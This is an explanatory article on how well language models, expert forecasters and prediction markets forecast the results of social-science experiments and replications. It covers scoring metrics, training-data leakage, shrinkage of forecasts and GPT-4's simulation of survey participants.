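# Can language models predict the results of experiments that have not been run?

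## What a forecast of an experiment is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Because that text covers much human behaviour and includes reports of many past experiments, researchers have started to ask language models what new experiments will find. The answer is a forecast, usually a single number for the size of an effect and sometimes a range. Most of this work concerns survey experiments and field trials in economics, psychology and political science, where researchers had already been testing for years how well human experts forecast results.

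*Demand for Anti-Trust* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2026) describes a plan for an experiment on American attitudes to monopoly. Each of 4,000 people would be shown one of five antitrust cases, which are legal actions against companies for abusing their market power. The cases involved Google, Apple, Meta, Live Nation and the eyewear firm Luxottica. Survey software would randomly assign each person to one of five groups. A control group would read nothing further, and each of the other four would read a different message about the company. One message gave its market share. Another argued that its dominance hurt consumers through higher prices, worse quality or less innovation. The third was about unfair practices, and the fourth was about an unrelated scandal. Everyone would then report how strongly they supported action against the company.

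The two economists filed this plan in the American Economic Association's trial registry on 4 May 2026, the day the survey opened. Their results appeared a few months later in *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?* (2026). In a summary for general readers, Perez-Truglia and Yusof wrote that the consumer-harm message raised support for the side suing the company by 0.45 standard deviations, and that the market-share message did little or nothing. A forecaster has to predict these effects from the plan alone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt asked language models 46 questions about this trial. One of the models was GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April, four days before the survey opened.

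Randomly assigning roughly 800 people to each group spreads age, party and other traits about evenly, so a difference between the groups' answers most likely comes from the message. The treatment effect is the average answer in the message group minus the average in the control group. Researchers often report it in SD units, dividing it by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's answers typically spread. If support ran from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 (an invented figure), an effect of 0.45 SD would be 9 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 67th percentile. The conversion also works for yes-or-no outcomes. If 40% of people sign a petition, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a rise of five percentage points is an effect of about 0.10 SD.

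A pre-registration is a public, dated description of a study's design and planned analysis, which researchers file before they know the results. Its original purpose was to stop them from picking the outcomes that came out well. It suits forecasting because it describes a study in detail without giving its results. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Leakage means that the result, or a hint of it, reaches the model through its training data or the prompt.

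### Two ways of asking

In one method, called simulated participants, the model answers in place of the people in the study. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique of the practice, describes a prompt with three parts: a person, a stimulus and a questionnaire. For the antitrust survey, the prompt might first describe a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18. It would then introduce the Live Nation case and, for half of the simulated people, add the consumer-harm message. It would end with the support scale and an instruction to reply with only a number. The researcher runs a prompt like this for each of hundreds or thousands of described people, then subtracts the average answer without the message from the average with it. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) followed this procedure closely, with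 as many simulated participants as the original studies had people. Its prompts copied the original question wording and hid the purpose of the study so that the model would not answer from what it had read about that study.

A simulation can give lifelike answers and still get the treatment effect wrong, because the effect is a difference between two averages. Suppose real people average 50 without the message and 54 with it. A simulation that gives 51 and 51 is within 3 points of both averages but predicts no effect, while one that gives 30 and 34 is 20 points too low on both but predicts the effect exactly. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this using three models and an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The link between realism and accuracy about effects was weak, and choosing models or prompts for their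 realism could make the effect estimates worse.

The other method is the direct forecast, in which the model reads a description of the study and states the expected effect without simulating participants. Vivalt's prompts contained the study plan, the question and instructions on units, with web search switched off. For a pricing trial, Vivalt asked by how many percentage points eight treatments, taken together, would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. For the antitrust survey, a researcher would give the model the registered plan and ask how far the consumer-harm message will move support for the plaintiff compared with no message. Vivalt also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of the model's forecast, and told the model to allow for both its uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the sample. A simulation doesn't produce such a range unless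 the researcher builds one in.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the share of effects whose direction the forecaster got right. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted sizes. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), an early test, a model directly forecast twelve effects from experiments in which language models had played the subjects. It got the direction right for ten, but its predicted sizes were on average 13.2 times too large. A high score may also reflect only optimism. Researchers tend to test things they expect to work, and Vivalt found relatively few negative effects when outcomes were coded so that an increase meant an improvement. If nine effects in ten are positive, a forecaster who always predicts a positive effect scores 90%. When the true effect is close to zero, as it seems to have been for the market-share message, the direction the experiment measures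 is close to random.

Correlation measures how closely forecasts and results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Suppose five messages truly raise support by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a forecaster predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is exactly 1, but the forecasts are too high by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is √11, or about 3.3 points. That is larger than the average effect of 3 points. Halving every forecast would remove the error without changing the correlation.

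| Forecasts when the true effects are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Correlation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (the same, halved) | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0 every time | undefined | 3.3 |
| 3 every time | undefined | 1.4 |

On squared error, then, the perfectly correlated forecaster ties with someone who predicts zero every time and does much worse than someone who predicts 3 every time. The doubled forecasts still work as well as the true effects for picking the best of the five messages. But a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

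Shrinkage means multiplying forecasts by a factor below one, as in the halving step. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, use it when combining human predictions. In practice the factor has to come from earlier studies, because the best factor for a new study isn't known until its results are in. A single factor can correct only an error that all the forecasts share. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), one of the strongest set-ups for simulating participants underestimated some published effects and overestimated others, which no single multiplier can fix.

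Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result, and mean absolute error is the average size of those gaps, ignoring their signs. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a test of how well people predict the effects of nudges on Republicans and Democrats, computed both from effects in standard deviation (SD) units. Squaring gives large misses much more weight. One miss of 0.5 SD counts as much as a hundred misses of 0.05 SD, so a few odd studies can account for most of the total. The median absolute error can instead hide large misses, since nearly half the forecasts can be far off without changing it.

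Interval coverage tests a forecaster's stated uncertainty. If a forecaster gives a 10th and a 90th percentile for each effect, about 80% of results should fall between them. If fewer do, the forecaster is overconfident. But coverage ignores width, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the studies can reach 80% by giving the same wide interval for each one. It also helps to check, as Vivalt does, whether forecasts with wider intervals have larger errors.

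The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a replication (a repeat of a published study with new data) will confirm the original finding. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Saying 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science (COS), which ran a public contest in predicting replications, used 0.25 as its benchmark, and no team beat it in the first round. That benchmark suits the contest because about half of the claims replicated. If 90% had, always saying 90% would score 0.09, so 0.25 would be too easy to beat.

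A Brier score also combines three things, as COS's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* explains. The first is the difficulty of the questions, which is greatest when outcomes split evenly. The second is resolution, or whether claims rated more likely to replicate do so more often. The third is calibration, or whether claims given a 70% chance replicate about 70% of the time. In the third round, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated against 29% of the bottom-rated ones, so the methods could still distinguish claims more likely to replicate from those less likely to, but only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. COS thinks poorer calibration may be the larger reason for the weak scores. The share of claims that replicated had fallen to 46%, from 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, and the teams may have anchored on the older figures. This explanation is a guess, because the round had only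 41 claims.

Some studies now report several scores together. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses five, including correlation, direction and error in effect size, but they are not all calculated from the same data. Only eight of the 15 studies supplied usable effect sizes, 25 in all, while the direction score used 42 comparisons.

### Noise and baselines

The result of an experiment is itself an estimate. In the antitrust survey, the difference between two groups of about 800 people has a standard error of about 0.05 SD before any statistical adjustment. This is how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect because of chance in who was assigned to which group. Someone who knew the true effect of the consumer-harm message would still expect to miss the published figure by about that much. Scores that compare forecasts with published results therefore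 understate how good the forecasts are.

The usual way to correct a correlation for sampling noise is to divide it by the square root of the share of variance in the measured effects that is not noise. Suppose the true effects of many messages have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each experiment adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured effects then have a variance of 0.0100 plus 0.0025, and 80% of it comes from the true effects. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, which is the highest correlation we could expect even from forecasts that matched the true effects exactly. An observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.78 after the correction. If the noise is as large as the variation in true effects, the maximum falls to 0.71, and an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.85.

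The repair can overshoot. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares patterns in people's questionnaire answers with patterns in models' answers, corrects the human side only, because the models' side has no equivalent measurement error. Its estimates of how reliable the human data were came out too low, and the corrected human correlations came out too high. In the example above, a researcher who put the real share at 50% when it was 80% would turn an observed 0.75 into 1.06, which is impossible. For squared errors Vivalt uses a different correction, and subtracts the squared standard error of each result:

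adjusted error = average of [(forecast − result)² − (standard error)²]

For the antitrust effect that takes off 0.0025. This only works where a study reports its standard errors, or enough to recover them.

An error of 0.1 SD would be excellent if effects were around 1 SD and useless if most were around 0.05 SD, so a score means little without a baseline, a forecast that anyone could make without thinking. Always predicting zero is hard to beat in fields where most interventions do little, but predicting the average past effect is usually harder to beat, as the table shows. Vivalt uses both baselines, calculating the average for each paper from all the other papers in the same period. This gives the second baseline a small unfair advantage, because it includes results that nobody had when the forecast was due. A tougher test would be to compare the forecast with a meta-analysis, which pools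 estimates from earlier trials of the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment, but often no such trials exist.

### Keeping the answer away from the model

Leakage can inflate all of these scores, and a small leak can inflate them a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leak as moving the forecast part of the way towards the truth. If a model without leakage would give a 50% chance to something that then happened, its Brier score would be 0.25. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 75% and lowers the score to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. Moving the forecast 30% of the way gives 51% of the possible improvement. The same arithmetic holds for squared errors in effect sizes. A model could therefore score much better because it partly remembers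 a conference abstract, even if it has not memorised the results paper.

Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff cannot establish whether answers leaked into its training data, because models also legitimately know more about the period close to the cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions about world events that resolved after each model's cutoff, where nothing could have leaked, and four of the five still showed the pattern that auditors read as leakage. The absence of that pattern doesn't rule out leakage either. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or comparing the model with a second one whose training ended before the test period began.

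A model's cutoff is imprecise. *OracleProto* (2026) points to evidence that the effective cutoff varies by topic and source, and Vivalt lists two dates for Claude Opus 4.6, May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data. Telling a model to ignore whatever it learned after a given date does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Fewer articles mention it afterwards, so someone writing questions from later news will rarely ask about its next results, and a question about a company's results therefore hints that the company survived. Tests on experiments probably have a similar problem, because a retrospective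 test can include only studies with reported results, and researchers may never report trials that collapse or find nothing.

How well a test is protected against the model remembering results depends mostly on when the forecast was made, and tests on published studies have the least protection. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reported 78% accuracy on 319 field experiments from the economics literature, but that figure may include results the model remembered. The 2024 test with AI personas, which covered 133 published findings, checked for this by giving the model a multiple-choice quiz on each original study. A correct answer suggested that the study was in the training data. The quiz is a sensible precaution against full recall, but a much weaker one against the partial traces that Zhang and Stadie describe.

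If a study's results were still unpublished at the model's training cutoff, they are much less likely to be in its training data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the largest test with simulated participants, on an archive of 70 survey experiments, included a set of such studies. Vivalt's 2026 test on economics registrations uses only such studies. The remaining risk is mostly that results were disclosed early. Vivalt found results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report that had come out before the papers, and excluded those studies. The study plan may also contain hints about the results. The plan for one trial, on how nursing homes select applicants, included racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot.

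Recording forecasts before the data exist prevents nearly all of this, apart from pilots. Researchers already collect human forecasts in roughly this way. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, posted a survey on the Social Science Prediction Platform in February 2026, while their own trial was still running, and offered payment for accurate answers. According to Bourne, in *Ordinary Americans Aren't Hipster Antitrusters*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof asked a panel of antitrust experts for forecasts before the experiment. The experts expected market share to matter most by far, but it mattered least. Anyone could do the same with a model by saving its dated answers before the first participant arrives, though a few dozen trials may take years to finish.

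## How well experts and prediction markets forecast study results

The antitrust experts were one panel predicting one study. The Social Science Prediction Platform has a much larger record of human forecasts. On this website, researchers describe studies whose results are not yet public and invite other people to predict them. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024 and had results for 66 of them. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts.

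Most of the forecasting surveys take five to 20 minutes. In one, Amanda Geiser and Ellen Evers ask how a "head" versus "heart" manipulation affects people's willingness to take a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $15. Others ask about cash grants to small businesses in Iraq, or the prices that laptop repairers charge customers who follow different scripts. Some surveys offer no extra payment, and some pay a flat fee. One that closed in November 2026 on the Social Science Prediction Platform paid everyone who finished it $5, regardless of accuracy. These forecasts therefore show what informed people think after a few minutes, and they might do better with more time and a reward for accuracy.

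### Optimistic but informative

The forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. Their average forecast for a study was still quite a good guide to its result, because studies with larger forecasts tended to have larger effects. In a thread announcing the paper, Vivalt suggested cutting predicted effects by about half as a rule of thumb.

Halving forecasts corrects partly for optimism and partly for noise. The largest forecasts in any batch are partly large by mistake, so results tend to be closer to the typical effect even when forecasters are right on average. The rule of a half therefore doesn't mean that the typical forecast was exactly twice the typical result. The rule is also an average over very different studies, so it may be wrong for any one kind of intervention.

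*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) took five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists had predicted experiments, and compared their predictions with chance, linear models and simple rules such as assuming that no intervention works. The scientists did no better than the rules and often did worse. This can be consistent with the platform's record, because forecasts of double the real effect, as in the earlier table, are only as accurate as always predicting zero, and any added noise makes them less accurate. Bowen found the scientists' predictions both noisy and too optimistic. Halving them might have made them more accurate than the rules, but a correction factor from the platform may not suit Bowen's experiments.

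*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports forecasts of a trial that had found no effect. The forecasters greatly overestimated the effect, and telling them about a pilot study made no difference. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to new information that the treatment did not work.

### Who forecasts well

Because many people forecast several studies, DellaVigna and Vivalt could also examine which forecasters were more accurate. Academics did better than non-academics, but only slightly, according to the first version of the paper. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy.

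More confident people made less accurate forecasts, which Vivalt traces to a group of persistently overconfident forecasters. Suppose Ana rates her confidence between 2 and 4 out of 10 and usually misses by about 0.05 SD, while Ben rates his between 7 and 9 and usually misses by 0.20 SD. Even if each is slightly more accurate when more confident, their pooled forecasts will show larger errors at higher confidence. The real data have the same pattern, with a weak positive link between confidence and accuracy within each person's forecasts. So it makes sense to trust a person's surer forecasts over their less sure ones, but not to trust Ben over Ana because he is more confident.

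Forecasters who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, enough for DellaVigna and Vivalt to identify a group of "superforecasters". Practice alone does not seem to improve accuracy, since frequent users of the platform did no better than other users. A paid panel of repeat forecasters did do better. In 2024 the platform's panel had more than 90 academic researchers who took its surveys regularly. It is unclear whether the panel did better because its members were academics, had volunteered for regular work or were paid.

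DellaVigna and Vivalt use these findings to build better forecasts, giving more weight to accurate people and shrinking the result. In a simple invented example, three people predict effects of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 SD. The third person's average squared error in earlier studies was half that of each of the others, so she gets a weight of one half and they get a quarter each. The weighted average is 0.20 SD, and halving it gives 0.10 SD. Weighting people in inverse proportion to their average squared errors is the best choice if their errors are unrelated. In practice the errors are related, because most people are too optimistic. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, so shrinking is necessary however large the crowd is.

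Shrinking an estimated effect also changes how many people a researcher recruits. An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. With that many people, it would have only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD.

### How a replication market works

Prediction markets on science are mostly about whether a published finding will replicate, rather than what a new study will find. The economist Robin Hanson suggested betting on scientific claims in an essay called "Could gambling save science?", and Almenberg and colleagues later tested the idea in the laboratory. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* summarises this history and describes an unusual market on the results of a social science programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

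The usual contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Replication normally means that the repeat finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. If the contract costs 0.60 tokens, a trader who thinks the finding has a 75% chance of replicating expects to gain 0.15 tokens by buying. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the final price can serve, with some caveats, as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding replicates.

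A market with only a few dozen traders may have no seller when someone wants to buy. The four large studies that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled all solved this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. It uses a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. To push the price up from p to q, a trader pays

cost = b × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

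and receives

contracts = b × ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

where b is a number that the organisers choose, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. Suppose b is 100 and the market opens at 0.50. A trader who believes the chance is 60% pushes the price to 0.60, which costs 22.3 tokens and buys 40.5 contracts. She gains 18.2 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 22.3 if it fails, so on her own view she expects a profit of 2.0. If she went on to 0.70, she would pay 51.1 tokens for 84.7 contracts and expect a small loss. She does best by moving the price to her honest probability and stopping there. If the next trader believes the chance is only 45%, he can spend 28.8 tokens to push the price back down, and collects 60.6 if the replication fails.

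Real traders have limited budgets. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), each participant got 10,000 points worth $50. Participants traded for two weeks and could read the original articles and the replications' pre-registrations. They could choose a side and a stake, or enter a probability and let the software suggest a trade that moved the price towards it. Unstaked points did not count towards their payment. On average, 48 people traded on each study in the first round and 40 in the second.

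### What the markets got right

Gordon and colleagues drew on four projects. Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on psychology studies that a large collaboration was repeating. Camerer and colleagues did the same for laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and for social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated each psychology study. In every project, participants gave probabilities in a survey before trading, and the comparison uses only people who did both. A market price or average survey answer of at least 50% counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate.

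| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Markets right | Survey right | Always naming the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Forsell and colleagues, psychology | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Camerer and colleagues, social science | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
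| All four, from Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, psychology | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

The last column is a demanding baseline, since nobody knows beforehand whether most findings will replicate. Still, the economics markets were no more accurate than predicting that every study would replicate, and the 2015 survey was less accurate than predicting that none would. Market prices were nevertheless informative across the four projects. Final prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for average survey answers.

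Forecasters did best on the projects whose replications were most likely to detect a real effect. In the economics project and the 2015 psychology project, replicators recruited enough people for about a 90% chance of detecting the original effect, but the real chance was much lower if the original estimate was inflated. In the 2018 project, they sought a 90% chance of detecting an effect 75% as large as the original and, if the replication failed, collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting one half as large. Many Labs 2 had even larger samples. The rank correlation between market prices and replication outcomes was 0.84 in the 2018 project and 0.76 in Many Labs 2, compared with 0.42 and 0.30 in the other two. Four small projects in different fields are too few to establish the cause, but a replication with too few participants often fails by chance even when the effect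 is real, and traders can't predict those failures.

Prediction markets are only slightly more accurate than surveys of the same people. In the 28 newer replications, the average absolute error was 0.40 for market prices and 0.46 for survey averages, but absolute error rewards extreme forecasts. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating minimises her expected absolute error by saying 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, and on that measure markets scored 0.22 and surveys 0.24, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 28 studies. Surveys also cost much less to run. However, the survey always came before the market, and people who know they are about to trade may think harder about their answers than people who only take a survey.

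A larger programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers and tested them on 37 strong replications (Mody and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*). One team used surveys and markets, and its median accuracy across its ways of scoring was 73%. The other had small groups discuss each paper and combined their answers mathematically, with a median of 68%. Both methods scored a paper that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. With only 37 outcomes, the difference in accuracy between the teams means little.

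### About half of findings replicate

The same programme produced the largest recent study of how often social-science findings replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results, which Tyner and colleagues published in *Nature*. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in fields from criminology to marketing, and 49% succeeded by the usual test of a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Expressed as correlations, the effects averaged 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original papers.

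The replication rate was unsurprising. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) put the rate in earlier large projects at around 50%. Yet traders in the four pooled studies set prices that averaged 63%, 14 percentage points above the actual rate, and prices in the newer study were 13 points too high. Traders could have removed most of that error by relying on the results of earlier projects, though few were available in 2012, when Dreber and colleagues opened their first markets. The smaller effects found in replications may also help explain the optimism on the prediction platform. People who learn typical effect sizes from journals will expect effects more than twice as large as those replicators find.

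### A formula that matches the markets

Traders can read the whole paper, judge its authors and draw on years of experience. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, tested how well replication can be forecast with almost none of that information. Their method uses the test results of all the original studies in a field to estimate how large the true effects there tend to be, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. For a single finding, it then averages the chance of a successful replication over all the possible true effects, weighting each by how common it is and how well it fits the reported p-value.

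A simplified case shows why the field matters as much as the p-value in predicting whether a finding will replicate. Suppose four in five effects studied in a field are exactly zero, and a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting each of the others. About 38% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 would then be real. A repeat of the same size would produce a significant result in the same direction 80% of the time for a real effect and 2.5% of the time, by chance, for a zero effect, so about 32% of these findings would replicate. With a p-value of 0.01, about 77% of findings would be real and 62% would replicate. If only half of the field's effects were zero, 57% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 would replicate.

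Vu and Faridani compared the formula with market prices on the 70 studies that had both. With each field weighted equally, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. This is closer to a tie than to the slight win for the formula that Vu and Faridani report. The formula was better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), equal in psychology (0.243 each) and worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190), so adding or removing one field could change the order. Both overall scores are also not far below the benchmark of 0.25.

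The formula was better calibrated than the markets. Its probabilities matched the replication rates closely, while market prices were too high on average. The formula used no replication results, but Vu and Faridani built it after those results were public, whereas the traders had to bet beforehand. Even a simple p-value cutoff helps predict replication. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings with higher p-values. So a good part of what traders know about replication is probably already in the original paper's statistics, and a forecaster who only matches the markets may be using little more than the p-value.

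The formula gives low odds of replication to findings that only just reach significance. If the repeat has the same number of participants, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in social science. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of these findings are false. A small study of a small effect reaches significance mainly when luck inflates its estimate, and that luck usually doesn't recur in the repeat. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. Vu and Faridani estimate that in economics, a finding at 0.05 has a 16% chance of being close to zero, which rises only to 21% after a failed replication and falls to 2% after a successful one. Markets pay out on whether the replication succeeds, so a trader who is right about the effect can still lose.

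### A price is not an effect size

A market price depends on the size of the replication as well as on the effect. Suppose two traders agree that a message raises support by 0.10 SD. If the replicators recruit 800 people per group, the standard error is 0.05 SD and the replication succeeds about 52% of the time. With 3,200 per group, the standard error halves and the replication succeeds 98% of the time. The price would rise from near 50% to near 100% even though the traders' estimate of the effect had not changed. In the three projects that Vu and Faridani studied, replicators mostly used larger samples than the original studies, which raised the expected replication rates by 30% to 36% compared with replications of the same size as the originals.

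Forecasters on the prediction platform, like experts in megastudies, predict how large an effect will be, usually before anyone has published an estimate of it. They have no p-value to guide them, and journals have not yet filtered out the weak results. A forecaster can be good at predicting replications and poor at predicting effect sizes, or the reverse. Someone who is wary of weak statistics may do well in a replication market but not know which of five new messages will change the most minds. Someone who ranks the messages correctly may still estimate every effect at twice its true size.

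The two tasks also need different baselines. For replications, a forecaster has to beat a Brier score of about 0.22, which both the markets and a formula based on p-values reach. For new effects, a new method should be compared with the average of several people's forecasts after shrinking. Comparing it with raw human forecasts would make it look better than it is, because simply halving those forecasts removes much of their error.

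## Tests in which the model plays the participants

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer ran the largest test of simulated participants and compared the results with pooled human forecasts. They collected 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answer in place of the participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported the work in an August 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

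### How the simulation works

Ashokkumar and colleagues followed the usual procedure for simulated participants. They gave GPT-4 prompts that each contained a demographic profile, the text for one condition and the study's outcome question, then calculated the predicted effect by subtracting one condition's average answer from another's. They also averaged over many versions of the prompt, because rewording the instructions can change a model's rating more than the condition's text does.

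The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85 in the preprint, and the team again reports a strong correlation in *Nature*. A correlation of 0.85 means that a straight line through the predictions accounts for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the measured effects. Some of the rest is sampling noise, which no forecaster could predict.

But the 469 effects come from 70 studies, nearly seven per study, so a correlation across all of them mixes two skills, predicting which topics produce large effects and predicting which message works best within a study. Suppose one study has true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and another has 11, 12 and 13. A forecaster who predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 13, 12 and 11 for the second gets a correlation of 0.95, despite ranking the messages backwards in both studies. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in a second archive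 of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome.

### The lay forecasters

For the preprint, the team also collected forecasts from 2,659 lay people, and the pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured effects. Hewitt and colleagues wrote in the preprint that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters, but in *Nature* they describe its accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The later wording is safer, because GPT-4's correlation was 0.06 higher, a small difference when the effects come from only 70 studies.

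Comparing GPT-4 with pooled human forecasts is fair because GPT-4's prediction is also an average, taken over many prompts, and averaging cancels individual mistakes in both cases. A single person's guess would usually do worse than the pool, so matching the pool is a higher standard than matching a typical person. Raw human forecasts that are too large don't affect the comparison, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The human forecasters were lay people, and experts might do better, although academics on the Social Science Prediction Platform beat other forecasters only slightly.

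### Published and unpublished studies

GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of many of these experiments, so the team separated the studies that were public by the model's knowledge cutoff from those that weren't. In the preprint, the correlation was 0.74 for the published studies and 0.90 for the unpublished ones. The *Nature* version reports more generally that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the cutoff.

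GPT-4 did worse on the published studies than on the unpublished ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it had mainly been recalling results. So recall of published results can't be the main reason for its high overall score. More likely, the model has learned general regularities in how Americans respond to arguments, frames and bits of information, and these apply to new studies as well as old ones.

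The higher score for unpublished studies may not mean that they were easier to predict, because a correlation depends on how much the true effects vary as well as on how far the forecasts miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that rescaled forecasts miss by 5 points in both groups of studies. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points in one group and 5.5 in the other, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.74. A gap as large as the one in the preprint can therefore arise without any difference in accuracy. Another possible explanation is that journals prefer surprising results, which are harder to predict.

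The split can't rule out early disclosure, which Vivalt also had to screen for, or hints in a study's registered plan. The model may also have read an earlier experiment with nearly the same design. This is fair, since a human expert would use it too, but the accuracy may not carry over to questions that nobody has studied before. The split also doesn't show that the published studies were free of leakage. Partial recall could have helped GPT-4 on them, in which case its real accuracy there was below 0.74.

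Researchers can't easily repeat this check with a newer model. The preprint has been online since 2024, and the data behind many American survey experiments are public. A model with a 2026 training cutoff may have read the results of all 70 studies, so a high score on this archive would be weak evidence that it can forecast. Researchers would need to test it on newer experiments.

### Effects that come out too large

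GPT-4 usually ranked effects well but overestimated their size. In the preprint, the best correction was to multiply its predictions by 0.56, which cut the root mean squared error from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points. That factor implies that the predicted effects were about 1.8 times the real size. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, says the predicted effects in that paper were around twice the real size.

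These errors need a baseline, and the published figures are enough for a rough one. If 0.56 is the factor that minimises the squared error, then

raw error² = rescaled error² + (1 − 0.56)² × average squared forecast

Based on the preprint's figures, predicting zero for every effect would have been off by 10 to 13 points, about as much as GPT-4 was before rescaling and about twice as much as it was after. The average squared forecast comes to about 469, so a typical raw forecast was about 22 points from zero, or about 12 after rescaling. Adding back the remaining error (the square root of 12.1² + 5.3²) puts the typical real effect about 13 points from zero. A second estimate, from the correlation of 0.85, is about 10 points.

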